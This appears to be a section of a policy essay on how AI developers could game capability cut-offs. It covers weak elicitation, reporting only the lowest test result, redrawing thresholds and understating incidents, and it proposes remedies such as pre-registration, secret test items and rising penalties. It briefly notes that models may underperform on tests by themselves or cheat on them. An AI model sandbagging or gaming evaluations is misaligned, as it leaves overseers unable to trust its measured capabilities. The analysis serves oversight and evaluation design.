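The simplest way to keep a model below a cut-off is weak elicitation, which means not trying very hard to bring out what the model can do. It doesn't require falsifying anything. Effort does affect results, and GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved when it was given better supporting software. But no one seems to have shown publicly that a company deliberately tested a model badly to keep it below a cut-off.

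Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what weak testing would do. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. A model can't pass tests above its true level, $y$. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity $r$, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed a threshold $y^*$ is

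$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - e^{-r\,(y-y^*)}$$

The chance that testers notice a model has crossed the threshold is zero at the moment of crossing. If the sensitivity of the tests, $r$, is 1, the chance reaches 50% when the model is 0.69 units past the threshold and 90% when it is 2.3 units past. Halving the sensitivity doubles both distances. A company that spends too little on tests therefore gets its warning late, and until then its results look the same as those of a company with a safer model.

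Bova and colleagues argue that competition makes this more likely, because it can keep companies from building good tests or acting on the results. They recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current estimate of a model's ability and tests of more severe dangers. This split limits how late a warning can come. Their model is theoretical, so it can't show how often companies underinvest. They also assume that every detection is genuine, which is doubtful when models cheat on tests.

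The best-known example of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking that asks people which of two models' answers they prefer. In 2025, researchers led by Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

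A company that wants its model to score below a cut-off can benefit from publishing only its lowest result. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the cut-off. A single test will put it below the cut-off 16% of the time. If the company runs five independent tests and publishes only the lowest result, that result will be below the cut-off 58% of the time. This is a reason to ask how many tests a company ran, but it is not evidence that any company has hidden results.

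Companies have redrawn their levels, as Anthropic did twice in 2026 with its threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is an honest correction or a way to avoid a result, and it may be both. The problem is older than AI. Sen quotes Friedrich Engels as saying that after England's New Poor Law of 1834, the official number of paupers fell from three or four million to one million, while those no longer counted remained just as poor.

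For incidents, the main fear is that companies will classify an event as not serious to avoid reporting it. The new AI laws are too recent to provide much evidence, but something close to this has been documented with driverless cars. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to the federal safety regulator but left out the dragging. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and paid fines, both to the regulator and to settle a criminal case. A yes-or-no count of crashes would still have been correct, because Cruise reported the crash but understated how bad it was.

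A model may also underperform on a test by itself, without anyone at the company intending it.

Companies don't always avoid a threshold when they have a reason to. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability even though the rating brought delays and new restrictions. But a company may also benefit from announcing that its model is powerful, so this case doesn't show that OpenAI would be as frank about an ability that customers don't want.

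### Which remedies might work

A company that writes down its cut-off before testing will find it harder to change after seeing the score. It should also write down which version of the model it will test, how many attempts and how much computing power the model will get, and how it will count refusals. Otherwise it can keep the cut-off but weaken the test.

Fixed rules don't stop people from gaming individual cases. Everyone in English hospitals knew the four-hour rule in advance, which is why the spike appeared at four hours. Rules also have to change sometimes, because tests become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing. When a company changes a threshold, it could rate its latest model under both the old rule and the new one to show whether the change affected the verdict.

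Keeping a cut-off secret removes the reason to concentrate on cases near it. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, taking 5 points off a score lowers its chance of reaching the cut-off by 5 percentage points, wherever the score starts (except very near the ends). In the poverty example, if the line were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the expected headcount would be 0.10, the same as the gap index. The official would then gain equally from helping any of the three.

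Keeping the cut-off secret would work only if an outside body set it, because a company can't hide a cut-off from itself. It would also be unfair to punish a company for crossing a legal line it hadn't been told about. Keeping the test questions secret is more practical, because the company still knows the rule but can't prepare for particular questions.

In the poverty example, suppose the government adds a second cut-off and also reports the share of people with incomes below 3. Helping the two people nearest the upper line leaves that share at 0.1, while helping the poorest reduces it to zero. Anyone who sees both figures can therefore tell whether the official passed over the poorest.

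Foster and colleagues describe a result by the economist Anthony Atkinson. If one population has a lower headcount than another at every poverty line in a range, it is also less poor on every standard index that rises when a poor person loses income, for any line in that range. Similarly, if one model has a higher success rate than another at every difficulty on Irregular's curves, the choice of cut-off can't change which model looks more capable.

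A regulator can also increase the penalty the further a company goes past the cut-off. Foster and colleagues mention researchers who measured how far rents exceeded 25% of tenants' income instead of counting the tenants above that limit, which changed the ranking of British regions. The same approach would suit reporting deadlines. If a company has 72 hours to report an incident and pays a fixed fine for being late, it has little reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline. A fine that rises each day would give it a reason to report sooner.

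England's health service has tried to rely less on its single four-hour target. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* reports that the target became one of several indicators in 2011. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that an official review in 2019 proposed four new standards, including the mean waiting time. A mean would give hospitals credit for shortening a twelve-hour wait, but they could also improve it by treating the easiest patients faster and leaving the longest waits alone. Publishing the mean with the number of very long waits would reveal this.

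An outside tester who doesn't profit from a model's release has less reason to go easy on it. But *Doing Business* shows that being outside isn't enough. The World Bank was scoring countries' business rules, not its own, yet its staff changed China's data while its managers were trying to persuade member countries, including China, to give the Bank more capital. An AI tester that depends on a company for access to models or for its next contract could have a similar conflict of interest. It would help if a regulator chose the tester, guaranteed access and let the tester publish without the company's approval.

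Publishing the score and the cut-off alongside the verdict reduces the benefit of scoring just below the cut-off, at least among people who read past the verdict. It doesn't help when a law or contract depends only on the verdict, and a company that weakened the test can still publish a misleading score.

Published margins would also let outsiders look for suspicious patterns, as Gruber and colleagues did with waiting times. If companies published 40 independent results within 5 points of a cut-off, and each was equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 28 or more falling below it would be less than 1%. Such a pattern wouldn't prove gaming, because companies might choose cut-offs just above what their current models can do, but a regulator could use it to decide which tests to repeat first. English emergency departments had 13.6 million visits in 2011/12, which made a spike easy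 to see. Only a few companies release a few models each year, so testers would have to combine results from many tests to detect a pattern.
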